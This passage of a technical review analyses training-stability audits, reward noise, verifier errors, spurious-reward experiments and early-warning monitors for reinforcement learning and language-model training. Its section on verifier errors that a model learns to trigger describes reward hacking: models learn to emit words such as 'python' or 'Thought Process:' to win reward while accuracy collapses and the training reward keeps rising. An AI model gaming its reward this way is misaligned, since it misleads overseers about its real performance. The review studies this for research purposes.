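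Noise may also lower the return without making the agent learn less, because it can prevent a good policy from carrying out its actions accurately. An auditor could separate these effects by pausing training at intervals and testing the policy without noise. She could also switch off the noise permanently in one copy of the run and see whether its performance catches up with the control's.

StabilityBench can also add noise to what the agent observes, but Zhang and colleagues report no separate result for this. They say PPO and TRPO were the algorithms most sensitive to environmental perturbations, but give no figures. Observation noise may do a different kind of harm from action noise, because the agent can no longer tell exactly what situation it is in. Storing the action the robot carried out would not fix this.

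### Masking tokens in language models

StabilityBench's random masking at 5 per cent affects about 51 of the 1,024 tokens in each sequence. Zhang and colleagues report no result for this masking, so they provide no evidence on whether their GPT-2 models would recover from it.

The effect would depend on where the mask appears. If the software masks tokens only in the text the model reads, and still trains the model to predict the original words, it would remove some useful context but leave the correct answers intact. BERT's developers deliberately masked 15 per cent of tokens in its normal training, so masking 5 per cent need not be harmful.

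If the software also replaces the words the model must predict, the model will learn to predict the mask. Suppose it gives the mask a probability of 0.05 everywhere and divides the other 0.95 among real words in the correct proportions. Its loss on clean text is then higher by −log 0.95, or about 0.05, so its perplexity is about 5 per cent higher. An auditor might mistake this for damage, although the relative probabilities of real words are still correct. She could check by removing the mask from the model's predictions, rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and recomputing the perplexity.

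## What happens when the reward or training objective is disturbed?

A disturbed reward changes what counts as a good answer, and the harm depends largely on whether the errors in the reward average out. Suppose noise randomly adds or subtracts 0.5 from each reward. Over 100 similar answers, the errors typically average about 0.05 in size, and over 10,000 about 0.005. If every answer with a particular word earns 0.5 too much, the errors don't average out, and further training makes the model use that word more.

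In RL with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models, a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If this verifier gives the wrong verdict with probability e, right answers earn 1 − e on average and wrong answers earn e. The gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, but random errors flip each verdict with probability e. The gap in average reward between right and wrong answers is then 1 − 2e. This gap is 0.6 at e = 0.2 and zero at e = 0.5, where the verdicts carry no information. Above 0.5, training favours wrong answers. If half the answers are right, flipped verdicts shrink the gap but leave the spread of rewards unchanged, so at e = 0.2 training needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many answers to estimate an update equally well.

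In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of verifier errors and use a more general factor, J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers accepted minus the share of right answers rejected. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones, so J was about 0.50.

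Many of these experiments use GRPO, a relative of PPO without a critic. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO scores each one against its group:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

### Random rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight mathematics model, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training.

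| What earned the reward | Gain after 300 steps, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss has a J of zero, so the model should have learned nothing from it. As a check, the researchers also gave every answer a reward of zero, and the model did not change.

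The gains mostly did not carry over to other model families. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate its training data. The four imperfect rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before this training, 65 per cent of its answers contained code, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 per cent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have added only about 10 points, so other habits probably changed too.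 Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" before this training raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

Rewards assigned by coin toss give an average advantage of zero, so it is less obvious why they would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which favours tokens the model already prefers. GRPO clips updates as PPO does, so once a token's probability has moved by about 20 per cent, only updates that push it back remain. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never rise by 20 per cent, because a probability cannot exceed 1, but if it falls below 0.72, only upward updates remain. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, where only downward updates remain.

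When the researchers turned clipping off, random rewards gave no robust improvement over 650 steps, though results varied so much between seeds that some runs improved.

### Leaked problems or a model that was ready to improve?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to leaked test problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were zero. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500.

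Only correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into its training data. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

The starting score was also misleadingly low. Qwen's official chat format lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that RL should at least beat what the original model achieves with better prompting, which requires no training. In an audit, an unfairly low baseline can make a harmful disturbance look useful.

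Leakage can't explain all the gains from random rewards, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in OLMo-2, a model outside the Qwen family. At one checkpoint, accuracy rose by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 per cent, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 checkpoints from the same late stage of pretraining, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three.

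One of their experiments closely resembles a perturbation audit. They took one checkpoint from the end of OLMo-2's main pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens later, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. They repeated this 16 times, for 500 updates each.

| Model that wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
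|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Both checkpoints received the same disturbance, so the difference within each row must come from their starting weights. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that a more accurate model gains more because it writes fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. This result counts against that account, at least as a full explanation, because both checkpoints learned from the same answers.

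In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the test score of the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent, but without the instruction no run exceeded 23 per cent. The contrast is informative, but the 68.5 per cent figure should be treated with caution because picking the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, which the random rewards were supposed to keep out of the experiment.

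*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also examines memorization and locates it in particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

Leakage and the chat format probably account for much of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that random updates can also bring out an ability a model already has, though unreliably. An auditor who sees a score rise under a disturbed reward therefore can't conclude that the model learned from that reward.

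### Random errors in the verdicts

Verifiers that are only sometimes wrong are a more realistic disturbance. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers experiments by Lv and colleagues, who reversed every verdict on some questions, and by Rad and colleagues, who randomly flipped verdicts while training models to write code.

| Experimenters | Disturbance | J | Score | Score without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
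| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 40 per cent of questions reversed | 0.2 | 72.02 | 75.85 |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 50 per cent reversed | 0 | No learning | 75.85 |
| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30 per cent reversed | 0.4 | Collapse | Not given in the survey |
| Rad and colleagues | Mostly wrong rejections | 0.3 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Rad and colleagues | Mostly wrong acceptances | 0.3 | 14.6 | 20.8 |

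Qwen's result at 40 per cent, where the average signal was only a fifth of its normal strength, may overstate how much noise training tolerates. The score is for MATH-500, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could also complete 21.2 per cent of those problems when given only their first 60 per cent. Llama collapsed with a J twice as large, so J alone does not predict the outcome. Reliance on Qwen is a weakness across the field, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family.

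The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group of answers. In another paper from the survey, Plesner and colleagues reversed every verdict in up to 15 per cent of groups, and the best reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run's. Reversing 10 per cent of individual verdicts lowered the best reward by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

GRPO's advantage formula suggests a reason. If the model answers a question correctly eight times out of eight, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. Reversing all eight verdicts leaves the advantages at zero, but reversing only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.6 and the other seven +0.4 each. Individual errors therefore add noise on questions the model has already mastered.

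### Errors that a model learns to trigger

Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning, but a model can learn to cause a consistent error. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct verifier. When the trigger was instead the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

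This danger may not show in the initial error rate. If one answer in a thousand contains the trigger, the verifier makes almost no mistakes at first. But an answer with the trigger always earns the reward, so it gains an advantage whenever another answer in its group fails. Training then makes the trigger more common, which increases the verifier's errors.

Verifiers can have exploitable weaknesses that no auditor added. One language-model judge gave credit for phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and after a model was trained against that judge, 94.26 per cent of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". When training used another judge, five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

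The training reward rises during such a collapse. An auditor who used it to compute StabilityBench's collapse time would record a successful run. She therefore needs a correct verifier to score performance, even while a faulty one trains the model. She also needs one when the reward comes from the model's own majority vote. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the training reward kept rising.

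Egashira and colleagues also tested a partial repair by using a correct verifier on some steps. When they used it every ten steps, a run that otherwise stalled was only delayed. They had to use it every two steps to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

A full audit would restore the correct verifier permanently, but GRPO might then recover slowly. At an accuracy of 0.6 per cent on every question, a group of eight answers has about a 5 per cent chance of containing a correct one. In the other 95 per cent of groups, all rewards are zero, so all advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal.

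### Reward scaling and reward noise

In a figure on reward scaling for simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues show PPO degrading while SAC and TD3 remain robust, but in their ablation text they describe SAC and TD3 as "more sensitive to reward corruption". They don't give the scaling factor or define "corruption", but StabilityBench's standard list includes additive reward noise and no scaling. If "corruption" means that noise, both results could be true.

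Scaling multiplies every reward by a constant. After a tenfold increase, PPO's critic still predicts rewards on the old scale, so its advantage estimates are wrong until it relearns. The critics of SAC and TD3 must relearn too, but the new rewards enter their stored experience gradually, which could explain why PPO is more sensitive to scaling.

Random noise could hurt SAC and TD3 more than PPO because they reuse each noisy reward more often. With StabilityBench's batches of 256 and one update per action, an experience stored at step 300,000 of a million-step run is used in about 300 updates, compared with ten under PPO's usual settings. Their critics therefore have more chances to fit the noise, and the policy may then favor actions whose recorded rewards were too high by chance.

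Neither argument is decisive. PPO combines many later rewards in each advantage estimate, and with StabilityBench's settings this makes the noise in the estimate nearly three times the noise in one reward. SAC, meanwhile, may be sensitive to scaling because of its bonus for acting randomly, which has a weight of 0.2 in StabilityBench:

c × reward + 0.2 × randomness = c × (reward + (0.2/c) × randomness)

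Multiplying rewards by ten has the same effect as cutting the weight on randomness to 0.02. SAC's apparent robustness suggests the scaling was mild or the software adjusted this weight automatically.

The ablation sentence may also mean only that SAC and TD3 are more sensitive to reward corruption than to changes in the data, in which case there is no conflict to explain. To check this, an auditor would need to test each algorithm with both disturbances at several sizes and score every run with the original reward.

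### Flipped gradients and smoothed labels

For language models, StabilityBench inverts gradient signs at a rate of 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that the models respond far more strongly to this than to a learning-rate spike or weight noise. The protocol doesn't specify whether the sign is flipped for each weight separately or the whole gradient is reversed on one step in ten.

On average, either method leaves 80 per cent of the gradient:

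0.9 × g + 0.1 × (−g) = 0.8g

The verifier's factor 1 − 2e applies here too, with e = 0.1. If the gradient is steady, AdamW's average gradient falls to about 0.8 of its normal value. Its average of squared gradients stays the same, because squaring removes the sign. The weight therefore moves about 20 per cent more slowly, which would be unlikely to cause a collapse.

The average can mislead when the learning rate is close to its stability limit. In the one-weight model of plain SGD, suppose the learning rate times the curvature is 1.9. A normal step multiplies the error by −0.9, while a step with the wrong sign multiplies it by 2.9. Nine normal steps and one flipped step together change its size by a factor of

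0.9⁹ × 2.9 ≈ 1.12

The error grows by 12 per cent every ten steps, whereas normal training would shrink it. Cutting the gradient uniformly by 20 per cent would have made training more stable. Gradient clipping does not directly protect against flipped gradients, because flipping a gradient does not change its size.

Label smoothing moves the target consistently. Suppose the true probability of the next token is p and the vocabulary has V tokens. With smoothing of strength 0.2, the best prediction becomes

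0.8p + 0.2/V

GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the second part is tiny for any likely word. The model's loss on ordinary text therefore rises by up to −log 0.8, or about 0.22, and its perplexity by up to 25 per cent. Further training under smoothing brings the model closer to this target, so it doesn't remove the rise.

As with masked targets, this rise may not mean that the model has learned less. Before recomputing the perplexity, an auditor could undo the smoothing by subtracting 0.2/V from each predicted probability, dividing by 0.8, setting any negative values to a small positive number and rescaling.

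### When two systems disagree about the same model

The learning signal can be wrong even when every reward is correct. RL for language models usually uses one software system to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how small differences between the two systems can destabilize training.

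The two systems compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. To correct for this, the training system weights each token by a ratio, which Zheng and colleagues split into two factors:

ratio = (old weights, training system / old weights, generating system) × (new weights, training system / old weights, training system)

Each entry is the probability of the token under the named weights and system. The first factor measures the disagreement between the systems. The second measures staleness, or how much the weights have changed since the model wrote the answer. Engineers often split a large batch of answers into several updates, so later updates use staler answers.

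The correct ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so small errors are much more dangerous when they are consistent, as with rewards. If every ratio in a 5,000-token answer is 1.001, the product is about 148. If the errors are the same size but independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the product typically stays within about 7 per cent of 1.

Because the full product varies so much, common methods weight tokens separately. Zheng and colleagues show that this amounts to an approximation, where δ is the amount by which a token's ratio differs from 1:

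(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

For 100 tokens with ratios of 1.001, the product of the ratios is 1.105 and its linear approximation is 1.100. For 5,000 tokens, the product is 148 and the approximation is 6, so the update no longer approximates the one that would increase the expected reward.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks (experts). A tiny numerical difference can make the two systems send the same token to different experts, and the systems' output probabilities may then differ substantially.

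Zheng and colleagues trained such a model, with 30 billion weights, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. When they used each batch of answers for a single update, a basic algorithm with the ratio correction was the most stable. With several updates per batch, stable training required both clipping and Routing Replay, a method that reuses the earlier choice of experts during training. Routing Replay makes the two sets of probabilities more alike, but the model it trains is slightly different from the one that would choose its own experts.

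An auditor could reproduce this accidental disturbance in a controlled test. She could start two runs from the same checkpoint, lower the numerical precision of the generating system for 50 steps in one before restoring it, and leave the precision unchanged in the other as a control. In a separate test, she could vary the number of updates per batch to change staleness without changing the generating system.

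## Do the general laws drawn from audits hold?

Zhang and colleagues use StabilityBench to support three general claims: good performance doesn't imply stable training, controlled randomness protects a run, and a learned summary of the run's measurements changes before performance collapses. They present these as patterns common to RL and language models.

### Does good performance imply stable training?

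The modest version of the claim is that a good score doesn't guarantee that a run can survive a disturbance. One counterexample is enough to show this, and PPO provides one. It collapsed after the learning-rate spike, even though its return had been about the same as SAC's and TD3's. This is unsurprising because the return depends only on the current policy, while recovery also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer's averages and any stored experience.

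Zhang and colleagues go further and call stability an "independently varying property". If stability varied independently, it would correlate little or not at all with performance across many systems. Comparing three algorithms with similar returns can't test this, because their performance barely varies.

These results also cannot support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the best models are often fragile. In undisturbed training on HalfCheetah, SAC and TD3 usually finish with higher returns than PPO. If they also did so in this experiment, the more stable algorithms performed better.

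An auditor could get a cleaner answer from a single algorithm by training PPO with 30 combinations of learning rate and batch size, applying the same spike to a copy of each run, and checking whether the runs that performed best without the spike lost the most from it.

### Are larger models more fragile?

Zhang and colleagues give no collapse rates to support their claim that optimizer perturbations do more harm to larger GPT-2 models. One of their figures plots meta-state deviation against model size and, according to its caption, shows a consistent separation, apparently between collapsed and stable runs. A separation like that doesn't show that larger models collapse more often.

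The learning rate could explain the effect. StabilityBench trains all three sizes at 0.0005, whereas developers usually lower the rate for larger models, which tend to become unstable at lower rates. Suppose that, in the one-weight model of SGD, the learning rate times the curvature is 0.15 for a small network and 0.3 for a large one. A tenfold spike in the learning rate raises these to 1.5 and 3. The small network's error then halves at each step of the spike, while the large network's error doubles. Halving the large network's learning rate would remove the difference.

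The larger models may also have been less fully trained. Each step uses 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the longest run, at 150,000 steps, covers about 4.9 billion tokens, or about six per weight for the largest model. Even the shortest run, at 50,000 steps, would give the smallest model 13 tokens per weight.

For weight noise, the dose itself is hard to compare. StabilityBench adds noise of the same absolute size to every model, but a neuron in a wider network adds up more noisy inputs. GPT-2's layers have a width of 768 in the smallest of the three models and 1,280 in the largest. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical change in one neuron's sum is

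0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28 in the smallest model
0.01 × √1,280 ≈ 0.36 in the largest

The largest model also has 36 layers instead of 12. If each layer adds an independent change, the total change grows by another factor of √3, to about 2.2 times that in the smallest model. The normal signal may grow with size too, so an auditor can't calculate an equal dose from the noise alone. She could instead adjust the noise until each model's loss rises by the same amount immediately after the injection, then compare how well the models recover.

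Altenbernd and colleagues' hardware-fault experiments show no clear trend with model size. Faults raised the final loss by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.08 in their three models, from smallest to largest. However, the fault settings differed between models, and the largest had only three seeds. Without faults, the largest model also finished no better than the middle one, so the experiment did not compare a weaker model with a stronger one.

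An auditor would learn little from a single run at each size. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) compares language models trained on the same data in the same order from different initial weights. Their ordinary fluctuations in loss coincided, but their spikes could occur at different steps.

### Does randomness protect training?

For RL, the claim about randomness concerns policy entropy, which measures how random an agent's choices are. If an agent chooses between options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

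−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

It is zero when the agent always makes the same choice. Some algorithms add a bonus for entropy to the training objective. To test whether entropy protects a run, an experimenter would vary this bonus within one algorithm. Zhang and colleagues list only one setting for each:

| Algorithm | Weight of the entropy bonus | After the learning-rate spike |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.01 | Collapsed |
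| SAC | 0.2 | Kept learning |
| TD3 | None | Kept learning |

TD3 is a problem for the claim because it survived without an entropy bonus. TD3 does add noise to its actions during training, but PPO also samples its actions randomly and still collapsed. The entropy bonus weights for PPO and SAC aren't directly comparable, because the two algorithms use the bonus in different objectives. The preprint doesn't report measured entropies, which could resolve the question.

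*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, offers some support for a link. It calls entropy per token the most useful warning sign, and says a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 signals that the model will soon produce nearly identical answers. For a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to probabilities of about 86 and 14 per cent, and 0.05 to about 99 and 1 per cent. But low entropy could be a symptom rather than a cause, because a model that is settling on one answer becomes less random whatever caused the problem.

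An auditor could separate cause from symptom by starting several SAC runs from the same checkpoint with different entropy bonuses. After their entropies diverged, she would apply the same spike to each run and compare that run with a control that had the same bonus.

For language models, Zhang and colleagues' example of protective randomness is gradient coherence, the agreement between gradients from different batches. This is an odd choice, because randomness makes gradients agree less. Suppose each batch gives the true gradient g plus independent noise with total variance s². The typical cosine of the angle between two batch gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, is then about

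‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + s²)

If s² is four times ‖g‖², the coherence is 0.2. Batches four times as large cut s² to a quarter and raise the coherence to 0.5. If every batch contained the whole dataset, there would be no sampling noise and the coherence would be 1. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe high coherence as a "consistent, low-variance learning signal". They are therefore not describing a shared law, since they claim that more randomness helps in RL but less helps in language models.

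They also write that algorithms that maintained entropy in RL "also maintained gradient coherence in LLM training". It isn't clear what this means, because PPO, TRPO, SAC and TD3 trained only the simulated robots.

### Do different disturbances cause the same response?

Zhang and colleagues found that gradient coherence fell sharply just after every kind of perturbation they plotted. They infer that different perturbations push training across the same boundary, and that a few dimensions are enough to describe how training becomes unstable.

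Some of this fall may come directly from the perturbation. If the software flips 10 per cent of gradient signs independently in each batch and then measures coherence, the expected coherence drops to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of its normal value, even if the network itself is unharmed.

A fall in coherence also may not distinguish runs that collapse from runs that survive. The preprint reports no recovery delay after a learning-rate spike or weight noise. If the figure includes those perturbations, coherence fell in runs whose performance held up.

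Even a perfectly consistent fall in one measurement would not show that the whole response is low-dimensional, because very different networks can have the same coherence. Zhang and colleagues would need to show that a few numbers predict a run's other measurements almost as well as many do.

### How the meta-state works

The meta-state comes from a recurrent model, which updates its summary of the run at every step:

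hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, yₜ)

Here yₜ contains the latest measurements, including losses, gradients and optimizer statistics, and h is the meta-state. The developers trained f on undisturbed runs so that it would learn how these measurements normally change together. They treat a departure from this pattern as a sign that instability is forming.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a joint summary is necessary because different failures appear in different measurements. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) partly supports this. It reports that several common measurements, including the size of weights and gradients, have no universal danger level, because a value that precedes failure in one network may be normal in another. But it proposes a different single measurement as an early warning. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the meta-state's warnings with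 those from its separate inputs, so their results can't show that combining the inputs helps.

Training the monitor only on undisturbed runs creates another problem, because a pattern it hasn't seen before may be harmless. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) took a healthy image network partway through training and continued training it with very small batches. After 25 batches, an internal measurement had risen to 6.98, compared with 6.48 in the normal run, while the losses differed by no more than ordinary noise. The network later became better at grouping similar images.

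The meta-state also has access to performance, since two of its four input channels are the smoothed trend and recent variance of performance. Suppose an RL agent's return starts at 3,000 and falls by 10 at every step, and the collapse threshold is 2,600. The return takes 40 steps to reach the threshold, so a monitor that merely copied the return would start moving up to 40 steps before the official collapse, without detecting anything hidden.

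To avoid this problem, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of monitors for training runs, excludes from its main comparison one monitor that reads the same quantity used to define 38 of the 100 failures.

### Did the meta-state move before collapse?

Zhang and colleagues summarize their evidence in three rows:

| Perturbation | Recovery time, in steps | Meta-state deviation | Spike intensity |
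|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate spike | −1 | 3.22 | 5.01 |
| Weight noise | −1 | 3.60 | 6.98 |
| Gradient sign flip | 113 | 8.35 | 219.30 |

In the paper, a recovery time of −1 means no observed delay. The value of 113 for sign flips means that performance returned to its earlier range after 113 steps. Yet the paper also reports that collapsing runs had much higher deviations and spike intensities, and only the sign-flip row fits this description.

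The two readings are compatible only if performance stayed below the threshold for 100 of those 113 steps, because StabilityBench counts that as a collapse even if the run later recovers. In that case, the table compares one long dip with two runs that had no delay, and it contains no example of a permanent failure.

The table also can't establish whether the meta-state deviated before performance collapsed. The deviation covers the 500 steps after the injection, so its peak of 8.35 could have come at the 400th step, long after performance had returned to normal. To show that the meta-state gives a warning, Zhang and colleagues would need to report, for each run, when it first left its normal range and when performance collapsed.

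The table's caption describes a different measurement window, which is just before the collapse for runs that collapse and the end of training for the others. By the end of a 50,000-step run, a perturbation made 30 per cent of the way through is 35,000 steps in the past. Its effects have probably faded by then, so surviving runs would look calmer even if they had responded just as strongly at first.

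The sign flips may also have been a larger disturbance than the other two perturbations. Zhang and colleagues don't report how long the flips lasted, and the table doesn't put the three perturbations on a common scale. A larger disturbance would probably move both the meta-state and performance further.

Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "descriptive temporal structure rather than a predictive or intervention-ready mechanism", and say they established the order by looking back from known outcomes. But in their supplement they call meta-state deviation a "reliable and domain-agnostic indicator of training fragility", which is a much stronger claim.

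Looking back from collapses can hide false alarms. Suppose a healthy run has a 1 per cent chance of crossing the alarm level at each check, and the software checks it 100 times. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The alarm could precede every collapse and still be useless, because it would also sound in most healthy runs.

Zhang and colleagues also connected the meta-state to the training process, so that the software would intervene only when it found signs of instability. They say they did this to test whether the meta-state contained useful structure, not to stabilize training. Without a description of the intervention or its results, this experiment adds little evidence.

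### Earlier models of hidden training states

The idea of summarizing a run with a few hidden states is older than StabilityBench. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a hidden Markov model to assign each checkpoint to one of a small number of states, based on 14 measurements of the network's weights, such as their average size and spread. The hidden Markov model received no performance data, so its states could not simply copy the loss or accuracy.

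Hu and colleagues trained 40 runs per task with different seeds. In one task, a small transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Two runs went directly from the initial state to the final one and learned the task after an average of 1,810 epochs. Another 34 passed through one intermediate state and took 2,950 epochs, while four took a longer route and took 5,450. They call an optional state associated with slower learning a "detour".

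Their results also show how much such patterns depend on the network. All 40 runs of a standard ResNet-18 image classifier passed through the same sequence of states. After the researchers removed its normalization layers and shortcut connections, the runs split into faster and slower groups, which took averages of 3,530 and 7,260 steps to learn the task.

This is better evidence that a few states can usefully describe training, partly because Hu and colleagues used held-out runs to choose the number of states. But they studied slow learning rather than collapse, and they linked the states to learning time only after each run had finished. They say they were not forecasting.

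### Forecasts with a known false-alarm rate

A real test of early warning uses only the data available at the time, fixes the alarm threshold in advance and includes healthy runs. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) does this for failures in text generation. It sets the threshold on one group of examples, applies it unchanged to another, and compares the results with alarms that go off at random. This comparison matters because even a useless alarm will often go off before a failure if failures tend to come late.

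Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) ran the largest test of failure prediction during training, in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They counted a run as failed if its loss became undefined or its final accuracy was below a limit chosen beforehand. They reserved 20 per cent of the settings for one final test and built a predictor from the rest.

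For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the predictor used the first five of 15 epochs and caught 270 of the 289 later failures. It raised about 12 false alarms in 493 healthy runs, a rate of 2.4 per cent. Across all six combinations of network and dataset, the false-alarm rate ranged from about 1 to 3 per cent.

The predictor performed strongly on failures that the researchers had not used to build it. But most of these failures came from poor training settings, whose effects are often visible from the start. Most of the failed ResNet-18 runs that it missed looked healthy for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed. These runs most resemble an audited run, which is going well until the auditor injects a disturbance that no earlier measurement can predict.

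Naik and colleagues also tested how much internal measurements improved predictions based on the loss and accuracy curves. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Adding gradient consistency and weight growth improved AUC in every comparison, but only by 0.002 to 0.021, so most of the useful information was already in the curves.

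A predictor may also work poorly on another kind of network. Naik and colleagues trained one on ResNet-18 runs to identify those with above-average accuracy. Its AUC was 0.996 on new ResNet-18 runs but only 0.716 on runs of a simpler type of network trained on the same images. Zhang and colleagues call an indicator "domain-agnostic", a claim that requires this kind of direct test.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* found forecasting harder. It tested monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The best eligible monitor caught only 41 per cent of the failures, but it typically caught them early, 60 per cent of the run's budget before the failure.

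A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee an early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the task a model is learning. The monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.0 per cent on held-out checkpoints. But among 24 runs that crossed the danger level, it raised the alarm early in four, at the crossing in 16 and late in four, so the median warning time was zero.

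Single measurements can fail in the same way, as gradient size did before the loss spikes in *K2-Horizon*. *Transport Instability Coordinates for Early-Warning Tests of Training Loss Spikes* describes a more active method that resembles a small audit. Each check applies several trial updates to temporary copies of the network, measures how far the updates move its internal representations, and then discards the copies. In transformers trained near the highest workable learning rate, the method predicted spikes better than loss trends or gradient size did at the same false-alarm budget.

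Some warning signs may exist before training starts. In *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability*, a preprint, Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) calculate a risk score from how information passes through an untrained network's layers. Five designs with scores of 0.45, 0.48, 0.58, 0.65 and 0.72 diverged in 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 of 24 runs. The number of diverging runs never fell as the score rose, but five designs are too few to establish a general rule, and the models were learning to predict random tokens. A score calculated before training also can't account for later changes in the weights or optimizer.

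### Monitors designed for a particular fault

Instead of learning a general meta-state, one can work out where a known fault should leave a trace. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* for rounding errors in attention, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens it uses. If these errors are repeatedly biased in the same direction, they build up in the weights instead of averaging out.

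Huang and colleagues measured how many directions the change in the attention weights was spread across over the last 500 steps. One of their measures, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared sizes in all directions divided by the square of the largest size. If a change has size 1 in each of ten directions, its stable rank is 10. If the size in one of those directions doubles, the stable rank falls to (4 + 9) / 4, or 3.25.

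Researchers injected rounding faults of three strengths into a language model with 8 billion weights and compared each run with an undisturbed one. Under the strongest fault, the updates' stable rank had fallen to 51 per cent of the control's by step 15,000, while their overall size was almost normal and the loss was still falling. The loss began to rise only near step 19,000, so the drop in stable rank gave about 4,000 steps of warning.

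This is much clearer evidence of an early internal signal than StabilityBench's table, because it gives the time of both events. It also counts against the idea that all disturbances look alike. At step 15,000, the attention measure that Huang and colleagues recommend was about 13 per cent below the control's, while a measure of how the model assigns tokens to its experts had changed by less than 0.6 per cent. When they changed the balance between experts instead, the token-assignment measure responded far more strongly than the attention measure.

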